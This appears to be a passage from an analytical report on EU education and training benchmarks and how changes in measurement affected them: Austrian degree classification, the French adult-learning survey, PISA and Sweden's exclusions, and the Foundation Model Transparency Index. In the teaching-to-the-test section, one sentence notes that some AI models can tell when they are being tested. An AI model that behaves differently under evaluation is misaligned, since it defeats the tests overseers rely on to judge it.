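The rest of Schneeberger's argument weakens the case. He held that the old scheme undervalued Austrian courses and that experts had long known this. In many countries, nurses, police officers, bookkeepers and technicians trained on level 5B courses, which counted as tertiary, while Austria put comparable training at level 4, where many other countries had few or no people. Austria had treated its school-leaving exam as the boundary between secondary and tertiary education, whereas the international scheme counted any course of two years or more after upper secondary school as tertiary. He also thought the low ranking hurt graduates and firms when they applied for jobs or contracts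 abroad.

Schneeberger wanted an analysis of which Austrian gaps came from classification and which were real. He did not suggest calling everything tertiary. The new scheme was UNESCO's, and Eurostat applied it to every country in the same year. Austria's government had also openly counted vocational college graduates towards its national target, so the new scheme offered it little gain on that target.

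*Monitoring of Austria's Efforts Within the Europe 2020 Strategy* (Janger, Bock-Schappelwein and colleagues, 2015), a report for the Federal Chancellery, noted that Austria was above the EU average only if these graduates were counted. The previous year, the economists' institute, WIFO, had found Austria below the average even with them included. The government commissioned and published the report, so it was probably not trying to hide the effect.

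On balance, officials had a reason to want the change, but the evidence does not show that they thought it unjustified or that the benchmark caused it. The change may not have improved the indicator, since a certificate that a student earns at 19 now counts the same as a master's degree. But short courses made up 14 of France's 48 points, nearly as large a share as in Austria, and those count too. If the old figures understated Austrian education, the correction was right, but presenting it as ten years of progress was a mistake.

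### Four weeks of adult learning

The survey question behind the adult-learning benchmark covers only the four weeks before the interview. Regular courses, seminars, conferences and private lessons all count, whether or not they relate to work. Learning alone from books or a computer does not count. The yearly figure is an average of four quarterly figures.

An earlier EU target was 12.5% by 2010. The average that year was 7.8%, and ministers had already raised the target to 15% for 2020.

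The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, reviewed the measure in 2020. A short period has advantages, since people remember recent training better and comparable questions go back to 1992. But the measure works best for long courses, because someone who finished a week's training five weeks before the interview counts as a non-participant. A rate of 10% in every quarter could mean that the same tenth of adults studied all year, or that a different tenth took a short course each quarter.

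Measured participation in adult learning depends heavily on the period the survey covers. In a special survey in 2003, 20.5% of adults said they had taken part in formal or non-formal training during the past twelve months. In 2004, when the regular survey asked about the past four weeks, the figure was 10.6%. Nearly all of the difference came from short courses outside the regular education system. Participation in regular education was 4.5% over twelve months and 3.3% over four weeks. Countries where adults mostly take short courses, such as Finland, therefore gain most from a longer period. The EU later adopted a twelve-month measure.

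The wording of survey questions also affects the figures. Each country runs its own survey in its own language, and the questions vary more than the single EU figure suggests. In a 2011 comparison of the national versions, cited by the Joint Research Centre, Holford and Mleczko found that the countries with the fullest questions, which gave detailed examples of what counts as training, also reported the highest participation. These included Sweden, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands. Fuller questions may raise reported participation, but a country with many kinds of adult education may also need a longer question to cover them. France later lengthened its own question, which comes closer to an experiment.

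### The French questionnaire

Before 2013, the French survey measured adult learning indirectly. As of 2007, interviewers asked about classes or courses in the past three months and about training under a work contract, but not about education in the past four weeks. Statisticians presumably worked out the four-week rate from the start and end dates.

Cedefop (2014) put French participation in adult learning at 5.7% in 2012, below the EU average of 9.0% and below Italy, Germany and Spain. It also reported that around 45% of French employees took part in employer-provided courses. The two figures cover different people and probably different lengths of time, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the survey behind the 5.7% figure was missing a lot of training.

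The French statistical office, Insee, introduced a new questionnaire in the first quarter of 2013. Insee's *Bilan Formation-Emploi* lists four new questions on training that doesn't lead to a diploma: group courses with an instructor; seminars, workshops and conferences; private lessons, including driving lessons; and supervised classes in culture, sport or leisure. Someone who would have said no when asked about "a training course" might now remember a workshop or a weekly pottery class.

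By 2018, according to the Joint Research Centre, the French rate was 23.6% among people aged 25 to 34 and 13.6% among those aged 55 to 64. Even the older group's rate was more than twice the rate for the whole population in 2012. The two figures imply an overall rate of around 18% or 19%, which is 12 to 13 points higher than in 2012. France had gone from well below the EU average to well above it. A list of the most improved countries that ignored the break in series would put France at or near the top, and other governments would learn nothing useful from its ranking.

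### The EU figure without the break

France has about a seventh of the adults in today's EU, so a rise of 12 to 13 points there adds about 1.8 points to the EU average. The average rose by 2.9 points between 2009 and 2019, so the French questionnaire accounts for about 60% of the increase. Everything else added about 1.1 points.

The new French method was closer to the EU's own definition, so it makes more sense to correct the 2009 figure than the final one. If France had used the new questions in 2009, the EU average would have been about 9.7% instead of 7.9%. From there, the EU needed to gain 5.3 points to reach 15%, and it gained about 1.1, or a fifth of the distance. In the published figures, it covered two-fifths.

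This calculation treats the whole French rise as an effect of the questionnaire. If some of the rise was real, the true gain was a little larger. The calculation also ignores smaller breaks in other countries' data, which could make the estimate too high or too low. The Joint Research Centre lists significant ones for Czechia and Portugal in 2011, Luxembourg and Hungary in 2015, Denmark in 2016 and Malta in 2017.

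The averages that include the UK show much the same pattern, and they don't require an estimate for France. The rate was 9.0% in 2012, before the new questionnaire. It was 10.8% in 2014 and 11.1% in 2018, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2019). The average rose by 1.8 points in the two years spanning the French change and by 0.3 points in the next four. At that later pace, the EU would have needed about another fifty years to reach 15%.

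Even the EU's 0.3-point increase since 2014 may partly reflect a change in measurement. Ireland's adult learning rate went from 6.5% in 2016 to 12.5% in 2018, with a break in the series in 2017. Ireland has only about 1% of the EU's population, but a six-point rise there is enough to explain around a fifth of the EU's increase.

The French case offers less evidence of gaming than the Austrian one. Insee began overhauling its survey in 2008, before ministers had agreed on the 15% benchmark. It enlarged the sample, added questions on health and disability, and simplified other questions. The new questionnaire also changed the level of the unemployment rate, which French politicians watch far more closely than adult learning. Insee said it introduced the new training questions to bring them closer to European concepts and improve their quality. The benchmark may have made Eurostat keener on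 better data, but nothing in Insee's account suggests that Insee wanted a higher figure.

Recalculating the older education series to match the new questionnaire would have prevented most of the confusion. The office did this for employment and unemployment but mostly not for education, so anyone who wanted a consistent trend in adult learning had to estimate it.

Belgium made the same kind of change in 2024. Statbel's *Break in the time series of lifelong learning in 2024* explains that Eurostat had encouraged member states to improve and extend their questions on lifelong learning, and that the Belgian office did so. The 2020 deadline had passed, but the EU had set new targets for adult learning. Statbel published a separate note to warn users about the break.

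## Basic skills: the benchmark measured by an outside test

The EU measured basic skills with PISA (the Programme for International Student Assessment), a test of reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' economic and social policies, writes the test, so no government could improve its figures by reclassifying a diploma or rewording a survey question. The EU aimed for fewer than 15% low achievers in each subject. It missed that target in all three, and the shares of low achievers have risen further since.

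### How PISA works

More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies sat the 2025 test, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026). Each country tests only a sample, and these pupils represented about 33 million 15-year-olds.

The OECD's *A review of the PISA 2018 Technical Standards in regards to exclusion* (2021) explains how sampling worked in the last round before the deadline. The test was for pupils aged from 15 years 3 months to 16 years 2 months, in seventh grade or above. National officials listed the schools that taught them, and in all but one country an international contractor picked which schools would take part. Each chosen school then listed its eligible pupils, and the national team used the contractor's software to select who would sit the test. Monitors hired by the contractor visited about 15 sites per country. A ministry therefore couldn't pick its best schools,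 but national officials and school staff still decided which pupils to excuse.

PISA sorts scores into levels. A low achiever is a pupil who scores below Level 2, which the European Commission describes as the minimum for taking part successfully in society.

The OECD runs PISA only every three years, presumably because each round requires questions, translations and new samples for dozens of countries. The 2009 round gave the benchmark its starting values, and only three more rounds took place by 2020, in 2012, 2015 and 2018. In the years between rounds, the yearly Monitor had no new scores to report. The pandemic delayed the 2021 round to 2022, so the 2020 target has to be judged on scores from 2018.

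### Results from 2009 to 2025

The table shows the share of low achievers in the EU. The 2022 figures come from Agence Europe's *Results of 2022 PISA study confront EU with twin challenge of equity* and, for mathematics, Agence Europe's *‘Education and Training Monitor 2024’, learning about sustainability and basic skills*. The 2025 figures come from The Brussels Times' *EU faces uphill struggle as one in three teens underachieves in school* (2026).

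| PISA round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19.7% | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| 2018 | 22.5% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| 2022 | 26.2% | 29.5% | 24.2% |
| 2025 | 31.3% | 33.9% | 25.9% |
| Target for 2020 | below 15% | below 15% | below 15% |

Results in the three subjects worsened at different times. The share of low achievers in mathematics hardly changed between 2009 and 2018, then rose by 11 percentage points in seven years. Most of the increase in reading also came after 2018. In science, the share rose by about half a percentage point a year throughout.

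Two problems make the reading figures slightly less certain than they look, though neither comes close to changing the conclusion. The European Commission had no Spanish reading results for 2018, so it left Spain out of the average. Its 2020 Monitor also gives 19.2% for reading in 2009, half a percentage point below the figure the Commission published a year later.

In 2018, only Estonia, Ireland, Finland and Poland met the target in reading. In Bulgaria, 47.1% of pupils were low achievers, as were 43.7% in Cyprus and 40.8% in Romania. Finland met the target even though its share of low achievers had risen significantly since 2009, while Slovenia missed it despite a significant fall. Ireland was the only other country where the share fell significantly, and it rose significantly in eight countries.

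### Why the shares rose

School reforms take a long time to show up in a test of 15-year-olds. Pupils who sat PISA in 2018 were mostly born in 2002 and started school in about 2008, a year before ministers adopted the benchmark. The European Commission argues that any successful strategy has to begin in early childhood, because gaps between rich and poor children tend to widen through school. But children who entered a programme at age four in 2010 would not have sat PISA until 2022.

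Slow reforms can't explain the 2025 results, though. Those pupils were mostly born in 2009, the year the EU set the benchmark, and they did worse than any earlier group in the table. The pandemic, which closed their schools when they were about 11, is an obvious possible cause, but the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* cautions that the data do not explain the global decline and that there is no simple relationship with school closures.

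Education ministries also have limited control over what pupils learn. Enric Prats, a professor of education in Barcelona, estimates in *Reacción a "Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report"* that Spain's central government takes only 25% of decisions on education policy, while the regions take 60% and schools 15%. Much of what makes someone a good reader is beyond the control of all three. Prats thinks screens may well have harmed reading but worries more about how poorly adults read.

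The breadth of the latest decline also suggests that national policy is not the main cause. Polskie Radio reported that reading results fell significantly in nearly every European school system in 2025, and that Poland was one of four countries where they held steady. Countries with very different schools probably got worse together because of something they share. Ministries still have some influence. The European Commission credits Ireland's progress to a national literacy and numeracy strategy and extra help for schools in poor areas, although it did not test what would have happened without them.

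Migration explains some of the difference between pupils but probably not much of the trend. In 2018, more than half of foreign-born pupils in Greece, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were low achievers in reading. The EU's widest gap between foreign-born pupils and those without a migrant background was 40 percentage points, in Germany. Even if every country had a gap that wide, the foreign-born share of the EU's pupils would have had to grow by an implausible seven points to produce the 2.8-point rise in low achievement in reading between 2009 and 2018. Results also got significantly worse in Slovakia and Hungary, where fewer than 5% of pupils had a migrant background.

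Governments faced no penalty for missing the benchmark, and they still face none. The EU set the same 15% level for 2030 and is again moving away from it. In November 2026 the European Commission responded with a package of reforms, including a proposed recommendation to governments on basic skills. Such recommendations are not binding (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline*, 2026).

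But the lack of a penalty can't be the whole explanation, since the EU nearly reached the preschool benchmark without one. A fine would have given ministries a stronger reason to raise test scores, but not a method for doing so.

### Sweden's excluded pupils

The OECD writes the questions and controls the choice of schools, which removes the easiest ways to distort the results. The repeated bad results are some evidence that this control works, since governments would surely have made them look better if they could. But schools still excuse some pupils from the test, which can distort the results, and in 2018 Sweden excused far more than the rules allow.

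A country may exclude up to 5% of its target population, counting both whole schools and individual pupils. Schools can exclude a pupil whose disability makes the test impossible, but they can't exclude a pupil just for poor marks. They can also exclude a pupil who is not a native speaker of the test language, has limited command of it and has had less than a year of teaching in it.

Sweden excluded 11.09%, the highest rate of any country. When the results came out in December 2019, its education agency announced a significant improvement. The newspaper Expressen then alleged that schools had left out too many immigrant pupils.

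The OECD had accepted the Swedish data, reasoning that a large, temporary rise in immigration explained the high exclusion rate. In a later review requested by Sweden's education ministry, it estimated the number of pupils that schools had excluded for language reasons and the number the rules allowed them to exclude. The estimates were similar, which the OECD took as support for its decision.

This is fairly weak support. Sweden's data protection law prevented it from giving the OECD the actual reasons for exclusion. According to the Sweden Democrats, a political party, the education agency's lawyers had decided in 2016 that the law required the agency to report disability and language exclusions together. The OECD also read the one-year rule broadly, leaving out time spent in preparatory classes such as Swedish as a second language, so a pupil who had attended a Swedish school for up to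 three years might still qualify for exclusion. Under that reading, schools could properly exclude more pupils, which makes a high exclusion rate easier to justify.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *The 2018 PISA survey* (2021) was more critical. It found shortcomings in how the education agency, Skolverket, followed up the exclusions, and in how both Skolverket and the government dealt with the doubts. The auditors interviewed about a tenth of the school coordinators and concluded that many had misunderstood the criteria. According to Skolverket's summary of the audit, the auditors found that the agency had followed the OECD's guidelines but had not done enough to ensure that schools applied the exclusion rules correctly.

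### How much the Swedish score could have changed

Excluding pupils raises the average score by roughly the share of pupils excluded, multiplied by how far below the rest they would have scored. If Sweden's excluded pupils would have scored 100 points lower, excluding 11% of pupils added about 11 points to its average, about 6 more than the 5 points that exclusions at the 5% limit would have added.

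The actual distortion seems to have been larger. Borger, Johansson and Strietholt linked the PISA sample to Swedish registers covering every pupil born in 2002. They could not know how the missing pupils would have scored on PISA, so they compared school grades and national test results. Pupils in the PISA sample did better than the whole year group by 0.19 to 0.28 standard deviations. That is an overestimate of roughly 25 PISA points, or about a year of schooling. Removing recent immigrants from the registers hardly changed the result.

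Exclusions alone are unlikely to account for all 25 points, because the excluded pupils would have had to score about 225 points, or roughly two standard deviations, below the others. Another 14% of the pupils selected for the test did not take it. Together, exclusions and absences removed almost a quarter of the pupils who should have counted, so an average gap of about 105 points would explain the 25 points. A gap of that size is much more plausible, so stricter rules on exclusion would have fixed only part of the problem.

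The Swedish government largely accepted that schools had excluded too many pupils, but it maintained that reading was still better than in 2012. Sverigedemokraterna objected that 2012 was Sweden's lowest result ever. Even the government's modest claim is doubtful, because Sweden scored 483 in 2012 and 506 in 2018, and subtracting 20 to 30 points from the 2018 score removes most or all of the gain. However, the 2012 sample may also have been biased, and the trend depends on how much the bias grew, which the register study could not measure.

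Sweden's next results are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it. Skolkoll's *Sweden 2022* reports that exclusions within schools fell from 9.8% in 2018 to 6.3% in 2022, while the reading score fell by 19 points to 487. The score probably fell partly because weaker pupils returned to the sample, but low achievement also rose across the EU in the same years.

The case made almost no difference to the EU benchmark. Sweden has just over 2% of the EU's population, so even if its true share of low achievers was 10 points higher than reported, the EU figure would rise by only about 0.2 points. There is also little sign of gaming. Coordinators who misunderstood the criteria could produce the same result as officials who wanted a better score. But the agency that announced the improvement also ran the test in Sweden, and it had little reason to look hard for errors in its favour.

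Sweden was one of sixteen participants that exceeded the 5% limit in 2018, and the OECD still included them all in its reports. Borger and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with national exams that suggests PISA overestimates performance by 11 points in England and 14 in Wales. The minimum standards are also loose. A country can meet them by excluding 5% of pupils, getting 85% of its schools to take part and testing 80% of the pupils selected there, which covers only about 65% of the pupils the sample is meant to represent. An outside test is a much better safeguard when the body running it also checks who is missing and rejects samples that break its rules.

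### Teaching to the test

Scores can also rise without broader learning if teachers drill pupils on PISA-style questions, but individual schools have little reason to do this. The OECD notes that pupils do not revise for PISA and that it does not affect their grades. In Sweden, only about one in 19 pupils in the year group sat the 2018 test, so if a school coached everyone, most of those pupils would never take it.

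National governments have more reason to care, because the results make front-page news. The OECD says that disappointing scores often lead to intense debate and substantial policy changes. A ministry might respond by making its curriculum or national exams more like PISA. Whether this counts as distortion depends on whether the skill carries over. Pupils who practise reading graphs for PISA may get better at reading graphs anywhere, in which case the ministry has improved the skill being tested. A better sign of coaching would be a rise in a country's PISA scores while its results on other tests stayed flat.

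The falling EU scores are evidence against widespread coaching, or at least against coaching that worked, but they don't rule it out in the few countries that improved. Pressure on schools may also increase. The European Commission's 2026 package will set up partnerships between schools in different countries, and each partnership will have a measurable plan to raise results in at least one basic skill, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). If those plans rely on PISA-like tests, schools will have a reason to drill students that they never had with PISA alone.

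A test without consequences has the opposite weakness, because pupils may not try. Like some AI models, they can tell when they are being tested, and they know that this test doesn't count. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that "hasty reading", meaning quick but inaccurate reading, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. If that is a share of pupils and the EU followed the same pattern, the increase is about half the 8.8-point rise in low achievers in reading. Lack of effort could then explain at most half of that rise, and probably much less, since many pupils who rush are likely to be weak readers anyway.

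## Benchmarks added late, refused or replaced, and how ministries used the Monitor

Governments decided together what the EU would measure, although they could not rewrite PISA. After 2009 they added benchmarks for graduate employment and study abroad, and rejected one for foreign languages. After the 2020 deadline passed, they changed three of the five original measures.

### Graduate employment

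The employment benchmark depended more on the economy than on what education ministries did. The share of recent graduates in work reached its lowest point, 75.4%, in 2013 (European Commission, 2020). The 82% target was barely above the 81.8% that the 27 current members had already reached in 2008. The benchmark used the raw employment rate. Comparing it with the rate for somewhat older workers, who face the same economy, would have removed much of the effect of booms and slumps.

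The rate also depends on which qualifications people hold. In 2019, 85.0% of recent graduates from higher education had a job, against 79.1% of those with an upper secondary vocational qualification and 62.8% of those with a general one. The EU was 1.1 points short of its target. It could have closed that gap without any group's employment rate rising if about 5% of all recent graduates had gone on from general upper secondary school to a degree and then found jobs at the same rate as other degree holders.

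Governments later narrowed the measure to vocational graduates and kept the target at 82%, with a 2025 deadline. This was slightly harder to meet because vocational graduates started from a lower rate. Their rate had reached 81.0% by 2023, according to the European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2024* (2024).

A companion target was for at least 60% of recent vocational graduates to have had some training in a workplace. The EU was already past it, with 64.5% in 2023. Graduates with such training were more likely to have a job (84.8% against 71.5%), but this may be because firms pick the stronger students for their placements.

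### Study abroad

For years there was hardly any data for the study-abroad benchmark. Even the 2018 figure for higher education, 13.5%, was only an estimate. According to the European Commission, the main obstacle was that students who take a whole degree abroad are recorded by the country they go to. Several popular destinations outside the EU don't record where their graduates came from.

The main set of targets for 2021 left out study abroad. A separate recommendation restored it in 2024, with higher targets of 23% of higher education graduates and 12% of vocational learners. The latest figures in the 2024 Monitor are 11.0% and 5.1%. The higher education figure is for 2022 and is probably too low, for the same reasons as before. Many of that year's graduates had also studied during the pandemic, so the apparent fall from 13.5% is weak evidence of a real decline.

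The benchmark levels rose, but the definitions became looser. Under the old benchmark, a student needed three months abroad or 15 credits. The Council of the European Union's *Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2026) also counts shorter stays worth at least three credits, and partly online stays, so a summer school might now qualify.

The vocational measure changed more. It used to be the share of young people with a vocational qualification who had trained abroad, but it now divides the number of learners who go abroad in a calendar year by the number who graduate that year. If a school has three year groups of 100 pupils, and the same four pupils in each group go abroad every year, then 12 pupils travel and 100 graduate. The indicator is 12%, although only 4% of graduates have been abroad. Few pupils travel that often, so the real distortion is surely smaller,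 but a 12% target on this measure is not twice as ambitious as the old 6% target.

Hungary openly refused the 23% higher-education target. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2025) notes that every delegation but one accepted the text, and that the remaining objection concerned the 23%. Hungary's opposition blocked the resolution on 27 November 2025, as Agence Europe's *No consensus in EU Council to adopt revised strategic priorities* reported.

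Hungary's statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2025) supports more study abroad and does not object to the measure itself. But the EU had imposed budget measures on Hungary over breaches of the rule of law, and by the Hungarian government's count these shut 217,402 students out of Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme. Hungary wanted the resolution to recognise these students' right to take part before it set any goals. The complaint about the target was reasonable, and it was also a convenient way to reopen the dispute over the budget measures. Ministers approved the resolution in June 2026 with the 23% target unchanged.

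### The language benchmark

In 2009 the Council of the European Union also asked the Commission to work on a benchmark for language learning. EU leaders had already called in 2002 for children to learn at least two foreign languages from a very early age, and for an indicator of how well they spoke them.

There were no comparable data on language skills, so a survey came first. The European Commission's *First European survey on language competences* (2012) reports that only 42% of the teenagers tested in 14 countries were competent in their first foreign language, meaning roughly that they could hold a simple conversation.

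The European Commission's *Language competences for employability, mobility and growth* (2012) then made a two-part proposal. By 2020, at least 50% of 15-year-olds should reach that conversational level in a first foreign language, and at least 75% of lower secondary pupils, up from 61%, should be studying two foreign languages. The second part measures how many pupils study two languages, not what they learn.

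The Council rejected the proposal. The European Commission later blamed "political sensitivities across some Member States and the lack of data sources", without naming the states.

The lack of data can't be the whole explanation. Ministers had accepted the study-abroad benchmark in 2011 with no comparable data, and this time they had a survey of 14 countries. The second part of the proposal didn't need the survey, because Eurostat already published how many pupils studied two languages. Still, the survey had run only once and would have cost money to repeat. Ministers may also have learned from the study-abroad benchmark not to adopt a target before they could measure it.

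We can only guess what the sensitivities were, and the facts below don't show who objected. Several countries, including Germany, Spain and the UK, did not require a second foreign language everywhere, so the 75% goal would have put pressure on their curricula, which EU law leaves to them. The test results were also embarrassing for some countries. In Malta and Sweden, 82% of pupils reached the conversational level, compared with 14% in France and 9% in England.

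The European Commission tried again in 2018, when its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)272* raised the question of a benchmark and repeated that the EU had no comparable data on language skills. Neither the 2021 nor the 2026 targets include languages. Of the four responses, this refusal is closest to changing what is disclosed. Without a repeat of the survey, nobody can say whether young Europeans have become better at languages since.

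### What governments said about the Monitor

It is harder to establish whether the benchmarks that did pass had any influence within member states. The fullest evidence comes from *Assessment of tools and deliverables under the framework for European cooperation* (2019), a study by the consultancies ICF and Technopolis for the European Commission's education department. They interviewed 87 people, wrote ten case studies, ran two online surveys and analysed a consultation of national governments that the Commission had held in early 2018.

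The surveys are the weakest part of the study. One went to participants in EU working groups and exchanges and got 129 complete answers, a response rate of 19%. The other went to people who were not directly involved and got 77, or 23%. People who thought the exercise a waste of time were probably less likely to reply. The study is also mostly about the working groups and exchanges, with only a short section on the Monitor and the benchmarks.

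In the study's consultation of governments, 62.5% of respondents called the benchmarks effective or useful. Just over 40% said that evidence in the Monitor had stimulated national debate, and 20% said it had stimulated reform. The study mostly gives the number of responding governments as 23, but in one place as 24, and 62.5% is exactly 15 out of 24. With 24 respondents, the other two figures would be about ten governments and about five.

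These are governments' own accounts, given to the Commission, which publishes the Monitor and paid for the study. Officials who deal with Brussels every week have some reason to be polite, but ministers also like to present reforms as their own idea. On balance, the answers are more likely to overstate the Monitor's influence than to understate it, and even so only about one government in five credited it with any reform. Respondents rated the exchanges between officials much more highly, calling them valuable for national policy in 92% of responses.

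According to the interviews, officials looked up where their country stood, quoted the figures in arguments with policymakers and used them to justify spending. Most of the examples came from countries doing badly on the indicator in question, often early leaving. This is consistent with publication working by embarrassment, but a minister who already wanted money for dropouts would also cite a bad ranking.

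Many governments wanted to adjust the age groups to fit their own school systems, which would have made countries harder to compare. Two warned against using the benchmarks to rank countries. Governments widely agreed that no new benchmarks should be added.

A year later, the European Commission wrote that the study had confirmed the value of the benchmarks in "ensuring impetus for reforms", which is a generous summary of five governments out of 24. The same document includes one concrete case, from Finland, which reported that people often cited the preschool benchmark in its national debate and that awareness of how it compared with other countries was one factor behind its new legislation on early education. This kind of evidence would show influence, but it is a single case and again comes from the government concerned.

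The Commission makes a bolder claim about early leaving. It says a combination of pressures allowed the EU to reach the target by 2020: recommendations to individual countries in the European Semester, advice from other governments, and a condition attached to EU funds that required member states to prepare a national strategy on early leaving. The latest figure in the same document is 10.2%, which is above the target.

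The condition on funding still matters because early leaving was one of the most successful benchmarks, and any effect of the yearly reports on it is hard to separate from the effect of the money.

The problem of evidence remains. The 2026 resolution, summarising the Commission's evaluation of the period since 2021, states that EU cooperation has succeeded in inspiring national reforms. It also lists the lack of systematic evidence of national reforms following EU initiatives as a major gap. If that evidence is lacking, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the cooperation inspired reforms.

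### The targets of 2021 and 2026

Governments agreed a new set of targets in 2021 and revised it in 2026. In the table below, the 2021 column is based on the 2024 Monitor and the 2026 column is based on the Council's resolution. Several of the latest figures come from the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the 2021-2030 European Education Area strategic framework* (2025).

| Measure | Target for 2020 | Set in 2021 | Set in 2026, for 2030 | Latest EU figure |
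|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early leavers, aged 18–24 | Below 10% | Below 9% by 2030 | Below 8% | 9.1% (2025) |
| Degrees | At least 40% of 30–34-year-olds | At least 45% of 25–34-year-olds by 2030 | At least 47% of 25–34-year-olds | 44.8% (2025) |
| Preschool | At least 95% from age four | At least 96% from age three by 2030 | At least 96% from age three | 94.6% (2023) |
| Low achievers in basic skills | Below 15% | Below 15% by 2030 | Below 15% | Reading 31.3%, mathematics 33.9%, science 25.9% (2025) |
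| Adult learning | At least 15% in the past four weeks | At least 47% in the past 12 months by 2025 | At least 60% in the past 12 months | 39.5% over 12 months (2022) |
| Graduate employment | At least 82% of all recent graduates | Not in the main set; separate target of 82% for vocational graduates by 2025 | Vocational targets postponed | 81.0% of vocational graduates (2023) |
| Study abroad | At least 20% (higher education) and 6% (vocational) | Not in the main set | At least 23% and 12%, with new definitions | 11.0% (2022) and 5.1% |
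| Low achievers in digital skills, eighth grade | None | Below 15% by 2030 | Below 15% | 42.5% (2023) |

The agreement against new benchmarks did not last. The 2026 resolution has fourteen targets in nine areas, including new ones for enrolment in science and technology and for students from outside the EU. It still says that none of them binds an individual country, though it now invites governments to consider setting national targets. Ministers postponed the vocational targets until the Commission had a strategy for vocational education. Xinhua lists that strategy as part of the November 2026 package.

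Governments also agreed to less ambitious targets than the Commission had proposed in 2025. It proposed cutting early leaving to below 7%, and they settled on 8%. It wanted at least 15% of pupils to be top performers in each PISA subject, and they agreed to 12%. The 2025 shares were far below even that, ranging from 4.8% in reading to 6.8% in mathematics, as The Brussels Times reported. A proposed target for 85% of eighth-graders to reach an adequate level of civic knowledge was left out for the time being. In 2022, 63.1% did.

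The Commission proposed that 50% of young adults should have a degree by 2030, but governments chose 47%. The share rose from 27.2% in 2005 to 44.8% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Women lead rise in EU degrees, nearing 2030 target early* (2026). That is almost 0.9 points a year. The EU needs about 0.4 points a year to reach 47% by 2030, half its usual pace, while the Commission's 50% would have required slightly more than the usual pace. Reaching 47% would therefore be very weak evidence that the target had any effect.

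### Better measurement or an easier test

Changing a measure after missing a target can look like an attempt to avoid accountability, and AI developers who revise their safety pledges face the same suspicion. One way to test it is to check whether the changes were mainly to missed benchmarks, and whether they made the benchmarks easier to meet.

By that test, most of the EU's changes look fairly honest. Counting preschool children from age three made the target harder to reach, because fewer three-year-olds attend. The new age group for degrees shortens the delay before new students appear in the figures. Someone who started university at 19 in 2021 will enter the count in 2027, before the deadline.

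Governments kept the same measure and the same 15% target for basic skills, the worst failure. They gave themselves ten more years to meet it, and a target with no penalty is easy to keep. But if they had wanted to hide failure, this was the obvious target to change first.

Study abroad is the most suspicious case. Governments missed the target, left it out of the next main set, and then brought it back with definitions that make it easier for a student to count as mobile. There are also decent reasons for these changes, since short stays suit students who have jobs or children and the old data were poor. But a rise in the new figure will not necessarily mean that more students are spending a term abroad.

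Adult learning is harder to judge. There were good reasons to replace the four-week question, especially after the French survey change, but the longer period also makes the result look better, at 39.5% instead of 10.8%. The distance to the target matters more than the level. In 2019 participation would have had to rise by 39% to reach the old benchmark. From the 2022 figure it had to rise by 19% to reach the interim goal of 47%, and by 52% to reach the 60% that EU leaders endorsed in 2021 for the end of the decade. The interim goal was easier than the old benchmark but the final one is harder, so the change doesn't look like a simple attempt to escape the target.

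The new measure makes it harder to hold anyone to the deadline. The figures come from the Adult Education Survey, which ran in 2007, 2011, 2016 and 2022, but not in 2025, when the 47% target was due. Eurostat is assessing whether to switch to the Labour Force Survey, which since 2022 has collected data on learning over the past twelve months. In September 2026, Eurostat's *SDG 4* (2026) described adult learning as on the rise. According to the Council of the European Union, ministers may revise the 60% target once they have confirmed the data source. Adjusting the target would be proper if the new survey gives a different level of participation, but ministers would be choosing the new number already knowing the latest results.

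## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

EU governments chose the education benchmarks themselves and could rewrite them, whereas university researchers write the Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions and award the points. AI companies can only decide how much to disclose and whether to cooperate with the researchers.

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT-4, that people can use for many tasks or build into other products. The index grades the developers of these models from 0 to 100 on how much they tell the public. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Most of the fall after 2024 came from a change in which companies the index covered.

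### How a company earns points

Each edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, with one point for each yes. The questions cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself and its risks, and what happens after release. For instance, one question in the first two editions was whether a developer disclosed the wages of the workers who prepared its data.

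Two researchers score every answer separately and then discuss any disagreement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores in the third edition. Each company then sees its draft scores and can contest them by explaining an answer, pointing to a document the team overlooked or publishing something new. In 2025 companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 answers each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. If that average rise covers all 13 companies, the mean score before they responded was about 31.

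Such a large gain from companies contesting their scores is partly the purpose of the index, since a company that wins a point by publishing a missing fact has become more transparent. A similar gain would be worrying in a school test.

The index measures disclosure, not safety. On one question, a developer earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, such as the level of danger at which it would not release a model, whether those thresholds are strict or lax. All questions also carry equal weight, so a company gains as much from publishing its water use as from publishing the results of its risk tests.

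The total score isn't a good guide to how much a company discloses about safety. In 2025 Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and OpenAI scored 35. But OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on safety measures built into the model, while Writer earned 40% of each. A low total isn't evidence of wrongdoing either. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives the same caution about its disclosure scorecard.

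### From 37 to 58 with the same questions

For the first edition, the team searched the internet for public information about ten companies. The highest score was 54. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, warned at the time that companies in the field were becoming less transparent (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023).

Seven months later, the average had risen by 21 points. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept all 100 questions and the standard for earning each point, but they now asked companies to submit reports answering each question. Fourteen developers did. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the change in which companies were scored explains little of the rise.

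The reports explain much more. Companies could include previously unpublished facts, and did so for 16.6 questions on average. Not all of these answers met the standard, but those that did were worth 14.2 points. Without them, the average score would have been about 44.

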